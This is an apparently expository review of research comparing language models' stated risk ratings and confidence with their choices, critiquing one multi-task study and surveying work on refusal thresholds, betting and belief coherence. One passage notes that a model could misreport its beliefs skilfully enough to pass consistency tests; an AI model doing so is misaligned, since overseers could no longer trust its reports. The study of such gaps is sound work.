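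In a 1980 defence of verbal reports, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are currently attending to, because the information is still in short-term memory. If someone asks them later, or asks for reasons they never considered, they have to reconstruct or infer an answer. On this view, a danger rating given during a task is most trustworthy when the person was already thinking about the danger.

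A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports part of this argument. It pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who worked silently. Saying their thoughts aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did. Explaining what they were doing did change their performance, usually for the better. So a researcher who wants to avoid influencing a decision should ask people what they are thinking rather than why they are about to act.

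People may also explain some choices better than Nisbett and Wilson's examples suggest. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people's accounts of how they had weighed the features of different options with weights estimated from their choices. The accounts were often accurate. These people had to compare several visible features, which they could notice and remember, whereas shoppers looking at four identical pairs of stockings had no such differences to report.

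## One set of tasks given to people and language models

Sun and colleagues gave 100 people and six language models the same three tasks. For each task, they collected a danger rating from 0 to 100 and a decision. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3 Max. Each model did every task 100 times.

Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models act consistently on their own ratings within a task. They also conclude that a model that is more cautious than the other models in one task tends to be so in the other tasks, and that the models differ from one another less than people do. The evidence for these claims depends heavily on when and how the models are asked for the rating in each task.

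### The three tasks

In the drone task, the participant flies a drone across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns, from the left edge to a goal at the right edge of the same row. Walls block the way, and hitting one drains the battery. An unseen wind pushes the drone up to three columns left or right at each step, so the participant has to infer the wind from how far the drone moved. Sun and colleagues count a participant as more cautious the more often it moves up or down on windy steps, relative to how often it moves right, towards the goal.

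In the triage task, the participant watches a simulated patient whose vital signs change over 9 to 12 updates. The signs are noisy, and the patient's condition can change. After each update, the participant scores the patient's risk. At any point, the participant can decide how urgently the patient needs care, using the Emergency Severity Index, a hospital scale that runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (not urgent). The task penalises participants more for underestimating urgency than for overestimating it.

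In the portfolio task, the three assets have low, medium and high volatility, and putting more money into the most volatile one counts as bolder.

| Task | Stated estimate | When the participant gives it | Most cautious decision | Boldest decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | Danger of the environment | After the flight | Mostly up and down moves | Mostly moves towards the goal |
| Triage | Risk to the patient | At each update, with the last one counting | Level 1 | Level 5 |
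| Portfolio | Market risk | Just before the allocation | Little in the volatile asset | Much in the volatile asset |

Triage already has five levels. For the other two tasks, Sun and colleagues used an algorithm to sort everyone's flights and allocations into five groups, which they ranked from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). These levels are relative to the other participants, so adding a much more reckless model to the study could move the boundaries and make everyone else look more cautious.

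### Turning ratings into a curve

For each person or model in each task, Sun and colleagues fitted an ordered logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that come in ranked levels. If x is the danger rating divided by 100 and Y is the decision, the model is

logit P(Y ≤ k) = θk − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4,

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The four values of θ are cut-points between neighbouring levels. The slope β is the measure of risk sensitivity. A negative β means that cautious decisions become more likely as the rating rises.

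Suppose a model has cut-points of −4, −3, −2 and −1 and a β of −6. At a rating of 20, x is 0.2, so the log odds of a decision at level 4 or below are −1 + 6 × 0.2 = 0.2. This is a probability of 55%, which leaves 45% for level 5. The same calculation with the other cut-points gives the full set of probabilities.

| Rating | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Expected decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
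| 20 | 6% | 8% | 17% | 24% | 45% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 69% | 17% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1.5 |

The expected decision is the average level, weighted by these probabilities. It forms a falling curve when plotted against ratings from 0 to 100, and Sun and colleagues use the area under that curve to measure risk attitude. The area is the curve's average height, so it lies between 1 and 5, and a lower value means more caution. In this example it is 2.7.

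Sun and colleagues warn against confusing area with slope. A model that chose level 3 whatever danger rating it gave would have an area of 3. A model whose decisions fell steadily from 5 at a rating of 0 to 1 at a rating of 100 would have the same area, even though its decisions depend far more on the rating.

The area also covers ratings that the decision-maker may never have given. If the model in the example gave only ratings above 60, more than three quarters of its area would come from the part of the curve below 60, where none of its choices were observed. A second model could have a β of −3 and cut-points of −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. At ratings between 65 and 85, the two models' expected decisions never differ by more than 0.2 of a level. Yet the second model's area is 2.2, so it would count as clearly more cautious because of the shape of the fitted curve at low ratings.

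This could be a problem in the portfolio task because participants have little reason to use the ends of the scale. The simulated market alternates between calm spells that last about eight steps on average and turbulent ones that last about six, so almost every 60-step history contains both. Comparing the curves only at ratings that both decision-makers often gave would avoid the problem.

### Do the choices follow the ratings?

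Sun and colleagues also ran 90 trials per model to check its consistency within a task. They showed each model the same situations repeatedly and measured how much its ratings varied, dividing the standard deviation by the average. They also grouped the ratings into bands and counted how often the model made its most common decision in each band. They report that most of the models had a stable mapping from rating to decision.

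A model can do well on both checks without acting on its ratings. If it always put 40% of its money in the volatile asset, however it rated the market, it would make its most common decision 100% of the time in every band. Only the slope β would show that its ratings made no difference. The checks are useful for ruling out models that answer more or less at random.

A model may answer one prompt consistently but answer differently when the prompt is reworded. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested when ten models would act and when they would ask first, using 48 questions in five equivalent formats. Between formats, the share of "act" answers changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that gave steadier answers to repeated questions also changed less between formats (ρ = −0.73), so Sun and colleagues' consistency results are some evidence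 that their models would behave similarly under another prompt.

**The drone task** is the weakest evidence of the three. Its rating comes after the flight, so it can't be the estimate that guided the moves. The model has also seen how the flight went by then, so the rating could be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models for this bias by checking whether their answers move towards the true value after they have seen it.

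The flight also affects the rating more directly. Suppose one pilot rushes through a map, hits four walls and then rates it 80, while another flies carefully through the same map, hits nothing and rates it 40. The bolder pilot gives the higher rating, which is the reverse of the pattern Sun and colleagues are looking for. Their results could therefore understate how much caution rises with danger. The rushing pilot would also look unusually tolerant of danger because it flew boldly through a map it rated 80, even though it may have expected no trouble before the flight.

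The measure of caution biases the result in the other direction. The wind blows left or right, so moving up or down can't undo its effect, and a pilot mainly needs those moves to get around walls. The start and the goal are in the same row, so if that row is clear, the sensible route is straight ahead, which counts as the boldest possible strategy. If walls block the row, the pilot has to move up and down and will probably hit more of them. Its flight then looks cautious, and it rates the environment as dangerous. The walls cause both, so they could produce the expected correlation even in a pilot that never considered danger.

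In the drone task, the model rates risk during the flight as well as after it. Before each move, the prompt includes a line headed "Current Risk Estimate", from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous), and the model must reply with a new number along with its move. Sun and colleagues interpret this number as an estimate of the wind, although the prompt describes it as an estimate of risk. They collect it but leave it out of their analysis. Including a danger number at every step could change how the model flies, just as asking people for their beliefs can change how they play a game. The description of the screen shown to people mentions the drone's position, the goal, nearby obstacles and the battery, but no running estimate of risk.

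This number would be more useful than the rating Sun and colleagues chose, because the model gives it during the flight, before the outcome is known. A researcher could compare the estimate shown before each move with the move that followed, among steps with the same nearby walls.

In the triage and investment tasks, Sun and colleagues asked for the rating at the time of the decision. They say that in the investment task this captures an active assessment rather than a later rationalisation, and they argue similarly for asking at every update in triage. This is a good reason, because a model that hasn't seen what happened to the patient or the market can't adjust its rating to fit the outcome. The same reasoning makes the drone rating suspect.

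Asking for a risk rating at the time of the decision can affect the decision, most clearly in the portfolio task. The model gives the rating and then the allocation in a single reply, so the allocation can depend on the number it has just written. A model that writes "risk: 80" and then puts most of the money in the volatile asset would visibly contradict itself. To avoid this, it might invest more cautiously than it would have without the question.

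Some evidence suggests that it matters whether models describe themselves and do the tasks in the same session. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared what 11 models reported about themselves with what they did in four tasks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that, in that study, models' stated intentions for a particular task agreed with their behaviour only when both came in the same session. They warn that in a shared session the behaviour may follow the earlier answer rather than any underlying disposition.

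In studies of other kinds of rating, the grouping and order of questions also affected the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had models score one business proposal from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, and reported that asking for all ten scores together changed the measurement compared with asking for each in its own prompt. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked two models for several related probabilities and found that the order of the questions substantially affected their answers.

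The portfolio result still shows that a model that has just stated its view of the market tends to invest in line with it, and many real systems ask models to write an assessment before they recommend something. But an operator who uses a model without asking for an assessment can't assume that its investments would respond to market danger in the same way. Asking for the allocation before the rating in a random half of the trials would show how much the order affects the result.

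The triage result has a different weakness, because the decision closely resembles the rating. A patient at level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index is by definition in a "high-risk situation requiring rapid attention". A model that scores a patient's risk at 85 and then chooses level 2 has described the same thing on two scales. A close match between the two answers shows that the model uses the scales consistently, but it is little evidence of whether the model would give the patient scarce resources.

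Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the triage scale all describe stable patients, who differ in how urgently they need attention and how many resources they require. Someone with a minor but complicated problem might belong at level 3 and someone with a rash at level 5, even if neither is in danger. A model that follows the definitions might then assign different levels to patients it rates equally safe, and Sun and colleagues' method would count the difference as noise in the model's response to risk.

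### Does a cautious model stay cautious?

Sun and colleagues ranked the six models by area in each task, from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Model | Triage | Portfolio | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The models rank in the same order in the triage and investment tasks. Without Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, the order is the same in all three.

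Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The six models form 15 pairs, and the drone and triage rankings disagree on the five that include Grok 4, so τ is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. It is also 0.33 for the drone and portfolio rankings, and 1 for the triage and portfolio rankings.

Sun and colleagues measure agreement across all three tasks with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings match perfectly. They report W = 1 (p = 0.017) for the five models other than Grok 4. For all six models, the ranks in the table give W = 0.62, with a p-value of about 0.10 on the same approximate test.

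The agreement among the other five models is probably real, although it is normally a serious problem to see the results and then leave out the one model that doesn't fit. If all the rankings were random, the probability that one model could be dropped to leave the other five in exactly the same order in all three tasks would be at most 6 in 14,400.

Sun and colleagues suggest that an operator who has measured a model's risk attitude in one area can predict it in others. But an operator who used the drone task to choose the boldest of these six models for triage would have picked Grok 4, which was the most cautious at triage. One failure among six models is a high rate for a test meant to support decisions about deployment, though Sun and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

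They attribute the exception to features of the drone task that interact with Grok 4. The timing of the ratings could also explain it, because they came before the outcome in the two tasks with identical rankings and after it in the drone task. If Grok 4 had more collisions than the others and rated its flights as more dangerous for that reason, it would look bolder at any given rating. Asking for a rating before each flight, based on a description of the map, would help separate these explanations.

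Even the agreement between triage and investment may reflect differences in how the models use the rating scale rather than in their risk attitude. If two models always made the same decisions but one gave ratings 20 points higher, that model would look bolder, because it would make the same decision at a rating of 60 that the other makes at 40. If the model with the lower ratings had the curve in the earlier example, with an area of 2.7, the other would have an area of 3.4.

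A model that tends to give high numbers could easily do so for both patients and markets, which would produce the same ranking in both tasks. This is a problem for Sun and colleagues' central argument that comparing decisions at the same rating separates a model that misreads danger from one that prefers it, because the argument holds only if both models use a rating of 60 for the same level of danger. To avoid this problem, researchers could compare what the models do in identical situations, without using the ratings, or ask for the probability of a checkable outcome, such as whether the patient will get worse within the next three updates.

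A model's ratings may also change when its preferences do. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models on choices between lotteries made by imaginary decision-makers with different attitudes to risk. It then gave the trained models a standard questionnaire that asks how likely someone is to take various everyday risks and how risky each one seems. The model trained on the most risk-seeking choices gave the highest risk-taking scores for financial activities and the lowest ratings of how risky things were.

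Suppose that this kind of training led a model to make level 4 decisions where it used to make level 3 decisions, while its rating of the same situation fell from 60 to 40. Both points could lie on the same curve. Under Sun and colleagues' method, the model would then be classed as having the same risk attitude but being worse at seeing danger, even though it was trained only on choices. For language models, the danger estimate and the attitude to danger may be harder to separate than the curve implies.

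Risk sensitivity was less stable than risk attitude. The models ranked differently by slope on different tasks, which Sun and colleagues take to mean that responsiveness depends on the structure of the decision as well as on the model. A good result on one task therefore may not hold on another. A model that becomes much more careful as its risk ratings of patients rise might hardly adjust its investments as its risk ratings of the market rise.

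Sun and colleagues also say that a model's capability and its risk attitude are unrelated, because models with similar scores on standard tests differed in how boldly they acted. Six models are too few to establish this. Even if the sample correlation were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to 0.8.

### Are models more alike than people?

The 100 people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the six models clustered near the human average. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models cover only a small part of the human range. They suggest that alignment, the stage of training that uses human feedback to make a model helpful and harmless, narrows the range by averaging over many people's preferences.

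Comparing the extremes of six models and 100 people exaggerates how much more the people vary. In samples from the same bell curve, the range of 100 values is about twice the range of six. Clustering is more informative, because if the models were random draws from the human distribution, all six would fall within its middle half only one time in 64. But the six are well-known commercial products that companies trained for similar purposes, and 100 people who all did the same job might be fairly alike too.

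People may also look more varied because Sun and colleagues measured them less precisely. Each model completed 100 trials per task. People had up to 15 minutes per task, and the description of the sessions doesn't give their number of trials. At one move per second, a person could complete about 45 drone flights of 20 moves in that time, so few people can have flown as often as the models did.

Fewer trials make each person's estimated risk attitude noisier, which spreads the estimates out. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.3 in area for both people and models, and fitting a curve to 100 trials adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With only 10 trials, the error would be about 0.32. If each model had 100 trials and each person had 10, the models' estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.32 and the people's 0.44, even though the true spread is the same in both groups.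 Sun and colleagues fitted each person's curve separately to avoid pulling individuals towards the group average, but this means a person with few trials can get an extreme estimate by chance.

The presentation also differed. People saw charts of the three assets' prices, while the models received 180 numbers. People steered a drone on a screen, and the models read a description of the nine squares around it. People may have varied partly because some read charts better than others.

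*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal trials. It used a foraging game that 764 people had already played. The player chooses one of nine locations, and locations further along offer more reward but a higher chance of a predator attack. The player has to learn that chance from experience. Okada and colleagues gave the game to 100 copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and each copy and each person played 120 rounds alone. They then estimated each player's risk preference as a number, with higher values for bolder players. The people averaged 0.74 (standard deviation 0.33), and the copies averaged 0.65 (standard deviation 0.19).

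So people varied more than the copies even with the same number of trials. The copies were identical until the game began, so they could differ only through randomness in their replies and luck with the predators. Their standard deviation of 0.19 is a rough guide to how much variation randomness and luck can produce. If the people's estimates contained the same amount, the standard deviation of their real differences would be √(0.33² − 0.19²), or about 0.27. Most of the variation among people in this game was probably real.

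Okada and colleagues also made the model's choices vary more by adding a short description of the player's attitude to risk to the prompt. Players described as cautious chose an average location of 3.1, neutral players 4.5, and bold players 7.2. People averaged 4.9. A single model can therefore produce most of the human range when prompted to. If Sun and colleagues' six models are alike, the similarity may reflect their default behavior rather than a limit on how they can behave.

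Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models and found that their risk preferences were surprisingly diverse, though stable for each model. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and a human comparison group. They report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made different risky choices from conversational models. The variation researchers find may depend heavily on which models they test.

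Ouyang and colleagues found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. That supports the idea that alignment affects risk attitude, but models can all become more cautious without becoming more alike. To test Sun and colleagues' alignment explanation, researchers would have to measure the same models before and after alignment and see whether the differences between them shrank. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the source of the models' attitudes from behaviour alone.

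A model can come close to the human average without reaching its decisions as people do. In a later stage of Okada and colleagues' game, players chose locations in pairs, and the pair's location was halfway between the two choices. Both people and models moved towards their partners. People did so partly in response to their partner's latest move, but the models showed no detectable response to it. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) makes a similar distinction about a gamble with an infinite average payoff, for which people will pay only a modest sum. A model that also offers a modest sum may not react as people do when the details of the gamble change.

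### Other comparisons of reports and choices

Several other studies share parts of Sun and colleagues' design. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models whether someone should take a proposed action. The models answered yes, no or uncertain and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The paper describes this rating as the model's own assignment, not a calibrated estimate of the risk. People only evaluated a sample of 140 pairs of responses, so the study has no human risk ratings or decisions to compare with the models'.

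*From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) used survey answers from people who had lived through a wildfire. Models used these answers to infer how much danger each person had perceived, then predicted whether that person had evacuated. The evacuation decisions were made by real people, but the danger levels are a model's estimates of what those people perceived.

Okada and colleagues come closer because they compared reports with choices in both people and a model, although the reports were about responsibility instead of danger. Players worked in pairs and said after each round how much of the credit or blame was theirs. People tended to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures, and those who did this more tended to give less weight to their partner's outcomes when choosing where to forage (r = −0.25). The correlation among the model's players was −0.15, but it shrank to −0.04,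 which is not statistically significant, after Okada and colleagues adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The model's reports therefore added almost no information about how its players treated their partners beyond what that distance already showed.

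## Language models' stated probabilities compared with their choices

In the portfolio task that Sun, Min and colleagues gave to language models, the risk rating came before the choice and could have influenced it. Other researchers avoid this by asking for a probability and a choice in separate prompts.

Most studies of this kind concern the danger of being wrong, such as answering a question incorrectly, missing a patient's illness or losing a bet. These dangers are milder than a flood, but researchers can check whether the model was wrong and can use its stated probability directly in the threshold rule.

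### When a model should refuse to answer

Suppose a model scores R points for a right answer, W for a wrong one and F for refusing to answer. If its answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns pR + (1 − p)W on average. This is more than F when

p > (F − W)/(R − W).

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4 and a refusal 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% confident. Refusing is the protective action here, so the action threshold is a 20% chance of being wrong.

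In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option multiple-choice questions and varied the scoring.

| Right | Wrong | Refuse | Confidence needed to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −8 | 0 | 89% |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 20% |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | 11% |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, an answer can lose a point but never gain one, so refusing is always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6–42% of the time under these scores. They also refused some questions when a wrong answer lost 1 point and a right one earned 4 or 8, although random guessing would have gained points on average.

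The models could do the arithmetic, because when Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a pure gamble, the same models refused 93–99% of the time under the scores in the last row. Wu and colleagues think the models have trouble combining three skills: answering the question, judging their confidence and weighing the expected score. When wrong answers lost 8 points, giving each skill its own prompt and passing the results along raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 per question, which is still below the zero a model would get by refusing every question. Listing the same steps in a single prompt hardly helped.

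Two replies printed by Wu and colleagues show that the same stated estimate can lead to opposite choices. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, and both replies gave a 95% chance of being right. In one, the model calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average and decided to answer. In the other, the model judged that the possible loss outweighed the gain and decided not to answer.

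The low refusal rates may also reflect values that the prompt didn't mention, since companies train models to answer questions. If a model acts as though answering were worth one extra point, the scores in the last row become 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it should always answer. Like the Parks, who stayed because leaving was expensive, the model could estimate the danger accurately and still have a high threshold for refusing.

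### Raising the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025. A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the run. Answering scores better than refusing on average only when the chance of being right is above the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. This threshold rises from 9% to 99% over the range of penalties. In some runs, the models stated their confidence in the same reply as their decision, which should have made it easier to keep the two consistent.

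The models hardly refused more often as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, which is reasonable because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

On a set of extremely hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions were consistent with their stated confidence 12% to 62% of the time. When Wang and colleagues replaced these decisions with ones made by applying the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence, every model's score improved. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

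Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and didn't use it. But refusing every question also scores zero, and none of the ten models scored higher. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged about 51%, so a rule that requires at least 91% confidence to answer would have made it refuse nearly every question. The improvement shows that the models answered far too readily, but it is much weaker evidence that their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

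Whether a model acts on its stated probabilities is separate from whether they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best match between confidence and decisions, at 62%, but its stated confidence was off by an average of 73 percentage points. It answered questions it claimed to know, and it was usually wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of a chess variant with hidden information, also distinguishes calibration from acting on stated probabilities, since a model can state well-calibrated probabilities and then ignore them.

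### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had seven models bet on real events. They first checked that the models understood betting by having them bet on a fair coin. The market probability of heads was 25%, and each model had $100. A model told to maximise its average winnings should bet everything on heads. A model told to maximise the logarithm of its money, which makes large losses matter more, should bet a third of its money on heads. GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models got every bet exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side on any bet.

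The main experiment used forecasting questions that had opened after the models' training data ended. The models gave their own probability estimates in response to one prompt. In another, they were given the market's probability and asked to bet in line with their beliefs. No model's bets matched the side its estimate favoured in more than 79% of cases, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. A model's choice of side under one goal agreed closely with its choice under the other, so the bets were not random.

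Only the betting prompt included the market's probability, and a model might reasonably adjust its estimate in response. Suppose a model puts an event at 30% and then sees the market at 60%. A "no" ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen, so by the model's original estimate it is worth 70 cents and the model should buy it. If the model raises its estimate to 45% after seeing the market's, the ticket is still worth 55 cents. Adjusting toward the market can explain why a model bets too little, but not why it bets on the wrong side.

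The models may have bet on whatever they expected to happen. If a model puts an event at 70% and the market puts it at 90%, a "yes" ticket costs 90 cents but is worth only 70 by the model's estimate, so the model should bet "no" even though it thinks the event is likely. A model that bet "yes" would misunderstand the odds, but its bet would still reflect its belief. This mistake wouldn't show up with the coin, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

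At even odds, the likelier outcome is always the better bet, so this mistake can't arise. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) used even odds when models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. The largest bets were right about 99% of the time and the smallest about 74%, so bet size carried information about accuracy. But the models reported their confidence only through their bets, so the result doesn't show whether bet size would match a separately stated probability.

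Pal and colleagues also ran two tests that don't involve odds. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it deferred to the user. The prompts set no numerical threshold, so the researchers checked only whether models searched or deferred more often when they were less confident. Models generally did, but the relation was moderate, and for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated.

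Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, although seven models are too few to estimate it well.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour in a role. It used the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Models predicted how a described character would play and then played as that character. The predictions differed systematically from the play, both for individual characters and across the whole group. The test covered predictions of behaviour, not estimates of danger, so a model could do badly on it and still act sensibly on the dangers it identifies.

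### What makes a stated probability a belief

Wang and Pal's tests both assume that the model adopts the goals stated in the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did not make this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four medical tasks, including detecting heart disease and assessing children with fever. They used one prompt to ask for the probability that a patient had a condition, and a separate prompt to ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Yamin and colleagues counted the stated probability as the belief behind the choice only if it met two conditions.

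One condition is that the stated probability must reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 (50%) have it. Of the other 60, 10 (17%) have it. The stated probability is right on average, but something in the patients' records must have affected the model's choices without affecting that probability.

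All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of the failure by how much better they could predict who was ill from the model's choice and stated probability together than from the stated probability alone. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, but by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In several combinations it made no noticeable difference.

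A model can fail because its estimate varies from prompt to prompt, even if it has no unreported information. Wolff and Folli suggested that people draw a fresh estimate each time they need one. If models do the same, a model's choice provides a second reading of the same uncertain opinion, so using it together with the stated probability predicts better than using the stated probability alone.

The other condition is that choices must shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Without it, a model that produced random numbers and random diagnoses would pass. Yamin and colleagues checked whether, under at least one set of values for the outcomes, higher probabilities always moved the choices towards actions that make more sense for an ill patient. They did not assume how much a model values each outcome. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the condition, and only Llama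 in the fever task clearly violated it. In the other six, the choices may not have shifted at every step.

If a model meets both conditions, its data look just like those of a roughly rational decision-maker who believes the reported numbers. Yamin and colleagues say this is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also meet both conditions.

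They also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If half the patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40% risk and non-smokers 20%, it should give 30% to a patient whose smoking status it doesn't know. The models' errors on this test were often much larger than those of a statistical baseline. Models that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a model can act in line with its stated probabilities even when they violate the laws of probability.

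### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each of a model's answers as an imperfect sign of a belief that nobody can observe directly, and ask whether one such belief can predict all the answers. A neighbour could judge how worried the Parks are about the river in a similar way, by combining what they say with whether they have moved the car and packed a bag. The approach follows the interpretationist idea that having a belief means behaving in ways the belief explains.

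Nine models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each of these three domains had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case.

Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number in one, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in another, and as one of five ranges in the third. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Each of the other 12 asked for a decision under a different condition, listed below.

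| Act if the probability is at least | Missing a real case is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33.3% | 2 | Win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 | Win 4 points or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 | Win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 | Win 19 points or lose 1 |

The three conditions in each row should lead a risk-neutral decision-maker to the same choice. A bet that wins r points with probability p, and otherwise loses 1, is worth taking when pr is more than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is more than 1/(r + 1). If r is 4, p must be more than 20%.

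Smolin and Wilder gave each case a single number z, between 0 and 1, to represent the model's belief. They assumed that the stated probability varies randomly around z, and that the probability of saying yes to each decision prompt follows

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit z,

where logit is again the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every case, and β has to be positive so that a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. The action threshold is the value of z at which the model says yes half the time. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the threshold is 25%. This model would say yes 10% of the time when z is 10%, and 90% of the time when z is 50%.

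They fitted these curves on some of the cases and tested them on others. In the new cases, they used the three likelihood answers to work out z and predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much worse for weak models. The predictions didn't improve when each case had two hidden numbers instead of one, or when the curves could bend more freely.

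For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could also fit the curves to two of the three kinds of instruction and predict choices under the third, or fit them to two domains and predict choices in the remaining one.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the full belief, where predictive power means the improvement over guessing. For example, suppose all the other answers together put 90% of pairs in the right order, and the stated probability alone puts 87% in order. Guessing would put 50% in order, so the improvements are 40 and 37 points, and the stated probability has 37/40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. This percentage does not measure how often the model acted correctly on its stated probability.

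Some of the decisions were also very similar to the reports. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and four of the 13 decision prompts gave the threshold as a probability. A model told to screen patients with at least a 20% risk will probably estimate the risk and compare the two numbers, so asking for its choice is almost the same as asking for the estimate again. The plain decision is a harder test because the model has to choose its own threshold. All the choices were hypothetical.

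### Good ranking with a misplaced threshold

The good results from Smolin and Wilder and the poor ones from Wang and colleagues can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated even if the model acts on it badly. Suppose such a model scores 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. It should answer only when it is more than 80% confident, but in this example it answers whenever its confidence is above 40%.

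| Stated confidence | Number of questions | Average score if it answers | Model's choice | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 20 | 0.75 | Answer | Answer |
| 85% | 20 | 0.25 | Answer | Answer |
| 70% | 20 | −0.50 | Answer | Refuse |
| 50% | 20 | −1.50 | Answer | Refuse |
| 20% | 20 | −3.00 | Refuse | Refuse |

The stated confidence predicts the choices perfectly, because the model is more confident about every question it answers than about any it refuses. But only 60 of its 100 choices are the best ones, and its expected result is a loss of 20 points, when the best choices would give a gain of 20. If the penalty rose to 9 and the model made the same choices, only 40 of them would be the best ones, because its threshold for answering would be even further from the right level, although its estimates would be just as good.

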